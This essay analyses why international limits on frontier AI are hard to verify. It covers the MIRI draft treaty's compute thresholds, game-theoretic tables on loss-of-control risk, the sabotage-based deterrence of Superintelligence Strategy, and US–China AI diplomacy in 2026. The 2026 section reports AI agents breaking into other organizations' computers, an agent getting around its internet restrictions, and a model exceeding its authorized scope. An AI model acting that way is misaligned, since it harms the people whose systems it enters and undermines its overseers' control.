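| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since the 1970s, satellites: almost no agreements |

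Satellites are usually credited with making the agreements of 1972 possible, but the missile case suggests that changes in the missiles and space rockets also helped. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft as for nuclear missiles, so the United States wanted inspectors at both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used launch pads. American analysts could tell them apart from above, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

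Civilian nuclear power is hard to tell apart from a weapons programme because the same facilities can make reactor fuel and material for bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but inspecting reactors would have revealed little else about the country's military.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" at the bottom right of the table. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and a government that let a rival examine the code might expose weaknesses in its weapons or its companies' products. They therefore expect efforts to limit military AI to fail, even if both sides would benefit. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, but a state could then respond only after a rival had done the damage.

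This is the best argument against reciprocal limits, although AI does not fit the theory neatly. The 24 technologies in the paper's data are weapons and the platforms that carry them. The paper excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does. Including them would have strengthened the apparent pattern, since no agreements limit them, but the paper acknowledges that states had little to gain from limiting many of them. The dead zone also contains only five cases.

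An agreement could avoid part of the problem by limiting the computing power that goes into an AI system, whatever the system is for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Training such a system currently takes thousands of expensive specialized chips, which only a few companies can make.

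The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP. It has four main limits:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many.
- It bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.

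Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the main limit. But it would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so some runs that should have been reported could escape notice.

Governments would combine sales records, factory tracking, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find the chips. They would then have to check what the chips were doing. Inspectors would not need to decide whether a run was military or civilian, because the draft bans large runs for every purpose. This removes much of the detection problem, but it increases E because the ban also stops civilian projects.

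Inspections could still expose secrets. A large data centre may hold company plans, medical records and military software, and the draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the need for visits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an AI system could inspect the site and report only whether the site complies. They call this idea speculative, and each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI system.

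Better algorithms would also weaken limits on chips over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes 432 now, and the limits would have to keep shrinking until they reached ordinary computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make advanced AI cheaper to build. It relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who could do this work. The research ban seems the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a government can't see what a mathematician has worked out at home.

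For now, the United States tracks chips mainly to keep them from China. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced licensing rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. China threatened to respond. Such rules may create records that a future agreement could use. But they restrict only one side, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the supply of chips harder to monitor.

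### A danger that both sides share

Battleships and missiles mostly threatened the other side, but advanced AI might also threaten the country that builds it if the system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new generation of AI would be worth 50 points to a country, counting U and E together, and that the country would lose 1,000 points if it lost control of the AI. If the chance of losing control is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 20 points and the country still has a net gain of 30. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50 points, which cancels the gain.

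But a country that does not build the system still suffers the same 1,000-point loss if its rival builds one and loses control. The next table shows a country's expected result when each programme carries the same risk. It adds the two risks together, which slightly overstates the total risk.

| Risk in each programme | Neither builds | Only this country builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
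|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| 2% | 0 | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| 3% | 0 | 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| 6% | 0 | −10 | −60 | −70 |

When the danger is 3 per cent, the country does 20 points better by building, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both build, and each ends up 10 points worse off than if neither had. In this range, the two countries have a reason to stop together but not to stop alone. At 2 per cent, both still gain from building, so they have no reason to make a deal. At 6 per cent, each should stop even if the other carries on.

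In the joining rule, the danger from a country's own programme adds to B and the danger from its rival's adds to A. If the danger is 3 per cent and there are no compliance costs, the government joins if 30 + 30p is more than 50, where p is the chance it gives to its rival complying. That chance must therefore be above about 0.67. If the danger is 4 per cent, it must be above 0.25.

The table leaves out the fear of falling behind. If abstaining while a rival builds would lose a country another 60 points, because the rival could dominate it, the country will keep building alongside its rival at any risk below 11 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first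 atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

Joint restraint is just as valuable despite this fear. At 6 per cent, two countries that both build still lose 70 points each, and they would lose nothing if neither built. But each would need stronger assurance that the other was complying, which brings back all the problems of inspection.

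Agreement is also much harder if the two governments disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 4 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. The worried government expects to be 30 points better off if neither builds than if both do, while the sceptical one expects to be 30 points worse off. The worried government could offer trade concessions, but it would have to give away its whole gain to make the sceptical one indifferent, leaving nothing to cover the cost of inspections.

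Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at between 10 and 25 per cent. There are no past cases against which to check these estimates. A government might also suspect that a rival who talks about the danger is trying to slow its AI development.

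Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders act. With the numbers above, that risk would be enough to make a country stop alone, unless it feared domination. Leading governments have not stopped, which suggests that their officials think the risk is much lower, expect much larger gains, or do not believe that anyone else would stop. Better verification could solve only the last of these problems.

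### An agreement or a threat of sabotage

Scher et al. and Hendrycks et al. both think an uncontrolled race could end in disaster, but they propose opposite ways to prevent it.

MIRI's draft agreement for an AI halt starts with the United States and China, and the halt could last for decades. Each country would have a veto on an executive council, and a technical body under the council would track chips and monitor training. Scher and colleagues want other countries to join because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. Members would deny chips to countries outside the agreement and sanction violators. If that failed, they could take stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

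They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and perhaps leak secrets. They also say that the political will for it does not exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning something before it exists, but note that its wording does not stop anyone from testing or accidentally making one. The precedent is also weak because armies kept the lasers they valued most, while this draft is meant to stop the systems that governments expect to value most.

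*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want the same dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. If one country tried to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its data centres with malware, and bomb them only as a last resort. Knowing this, no country would try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the AI powers.

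One advantage of sabotage over persuasion is that it can restrain a government that does not believe in the danger. In the table, building alone was worth 40 points at a 1 per cent risk. Suppose that the project takes resources worth 10 points and that a rival has an 80 per cent chance of wrecking it. The remaining one-in-five chance of 40 points is worth only 8, less than the 10 it takes to build, so the government should not build even if it still puts the risk at 1 per cent.

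But the threat works only if rivals can recognize a dangerous project in time, and a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one serving customers. A false alarm could lead to an attack on harmless facilities, and the country attacked might retaliate against targets other than computers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals need not guess. Both countries have kept expanding their data centres, so neither seems deterred so far, although they may not yet be close to building anything a rival would attack.

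The two designs are more alike than this suggests. Both depend on tracking chips and inspecting data centres, and both use force as the final step against a project that will not stop. The MIRI draft also partly answers the complaint about unenforceable treaties, since most of its text is about verification and enforcement. The designs differ mainly in whether the agreement or the threat comes first. Scher and colleagues want governments to agree before they threaten anyone, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections.

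### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 because they were worried about losing control of their systems. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after some of its models broke into three organizations during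 badly configured tests.

These companies did not wait for their competitors to stop, so in the joining rule, B was larger than the cost even when p was zero. But the cost was small, because a company that pauses for a few weeks loses very little of what it expects to earn over years. The pauses are good evidence that an actual accident can change a developer's behaviour, but weak evidence that a developer would accept a long halt.

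Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever anyone else did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. The rule would predict this, since a company gives up little by admitting evaluators but could lose a great deal by slowing down while rivals speed up. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

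President Trump was not persuaded either. He said in late September that the United States would not slow down, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. He had just agreed with Xi to begin regular talks on AI, which were to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also promised a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text says AI, but "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about the systems that MIRI wants to ban.

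Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stop AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine reports that Trump also admitted the technology has some bad elements and needs careful handling.

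Xi was proposing coordination rather than a halt, although his position sounds more favourable to limits. China is also behind in the most capable systems and short of advanced chips. A limit that froze both countries in place might therefore suit China even less than it would suit the United States, while one that slowed only the leader would suit China very well. It is unclear from Xi's words which kind he would accept.

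Comparing tests and reporting accidents requires almost no sacrifice from either side, so the dialogue mostly belongs with the limits that are easy to accept. It might still help with the harder ones. Disagreement about the risk is one of the main obstacles to a deal, and American and Chinese officials' estimates of it might move closer together if they saw the same test results. An alert about a serious accident could have the same effect more quickly. But both governments have reasons to hide embarrassing failures, and neither has said that it wants the talks to lead to limits on development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

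### A ban led by countries without frontier developers

Countries without frontier AI companies could write a treaty without waiting for the United States and China, as other countries did with mines and nuclear weapons. Limits on AI have some public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

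A treaty of this kind could make some investors and customers avoid companies that ignored it, as a Dutch pension fund did with makers of nuclear weapons. It might affect researchers more. If at most tens of thousands of people can do this work, a company would notice if a few thousand came to think it disgraceful and left. But the most cautious would probably leave first, and those who stayed might be less careful.

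Some of these countries also have power that the nuclear ban's members lack. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Malaysia and Brazil have data centres that foreign companies use. Such countries could slow large training projects by refusing to supply or host them, without persuading anyone that the projects were wrong. But they would lose a lot of income, and Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American protection. They are therefore much less likely to join than countries with nothing to sell.

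Stigma would also be harder to create than it was for mines, because superintelligence has no victims yet, and the companies trying to build it sell products that many people like and use every day. The American government's use of "super intelligence" for all AI adds to the difficulty, because a call to ban superintelligence may now sound like a call to ban the software on people's phones.

Even if most of the world joined a treaty banning superintelligence without the United States and China, an accident in an American or Chinese data centre could harm its members just as badly as if they had never joined. By contrast, a country that joins the mine ban can make its children safer by clearing its own fields, whatever Russia does.
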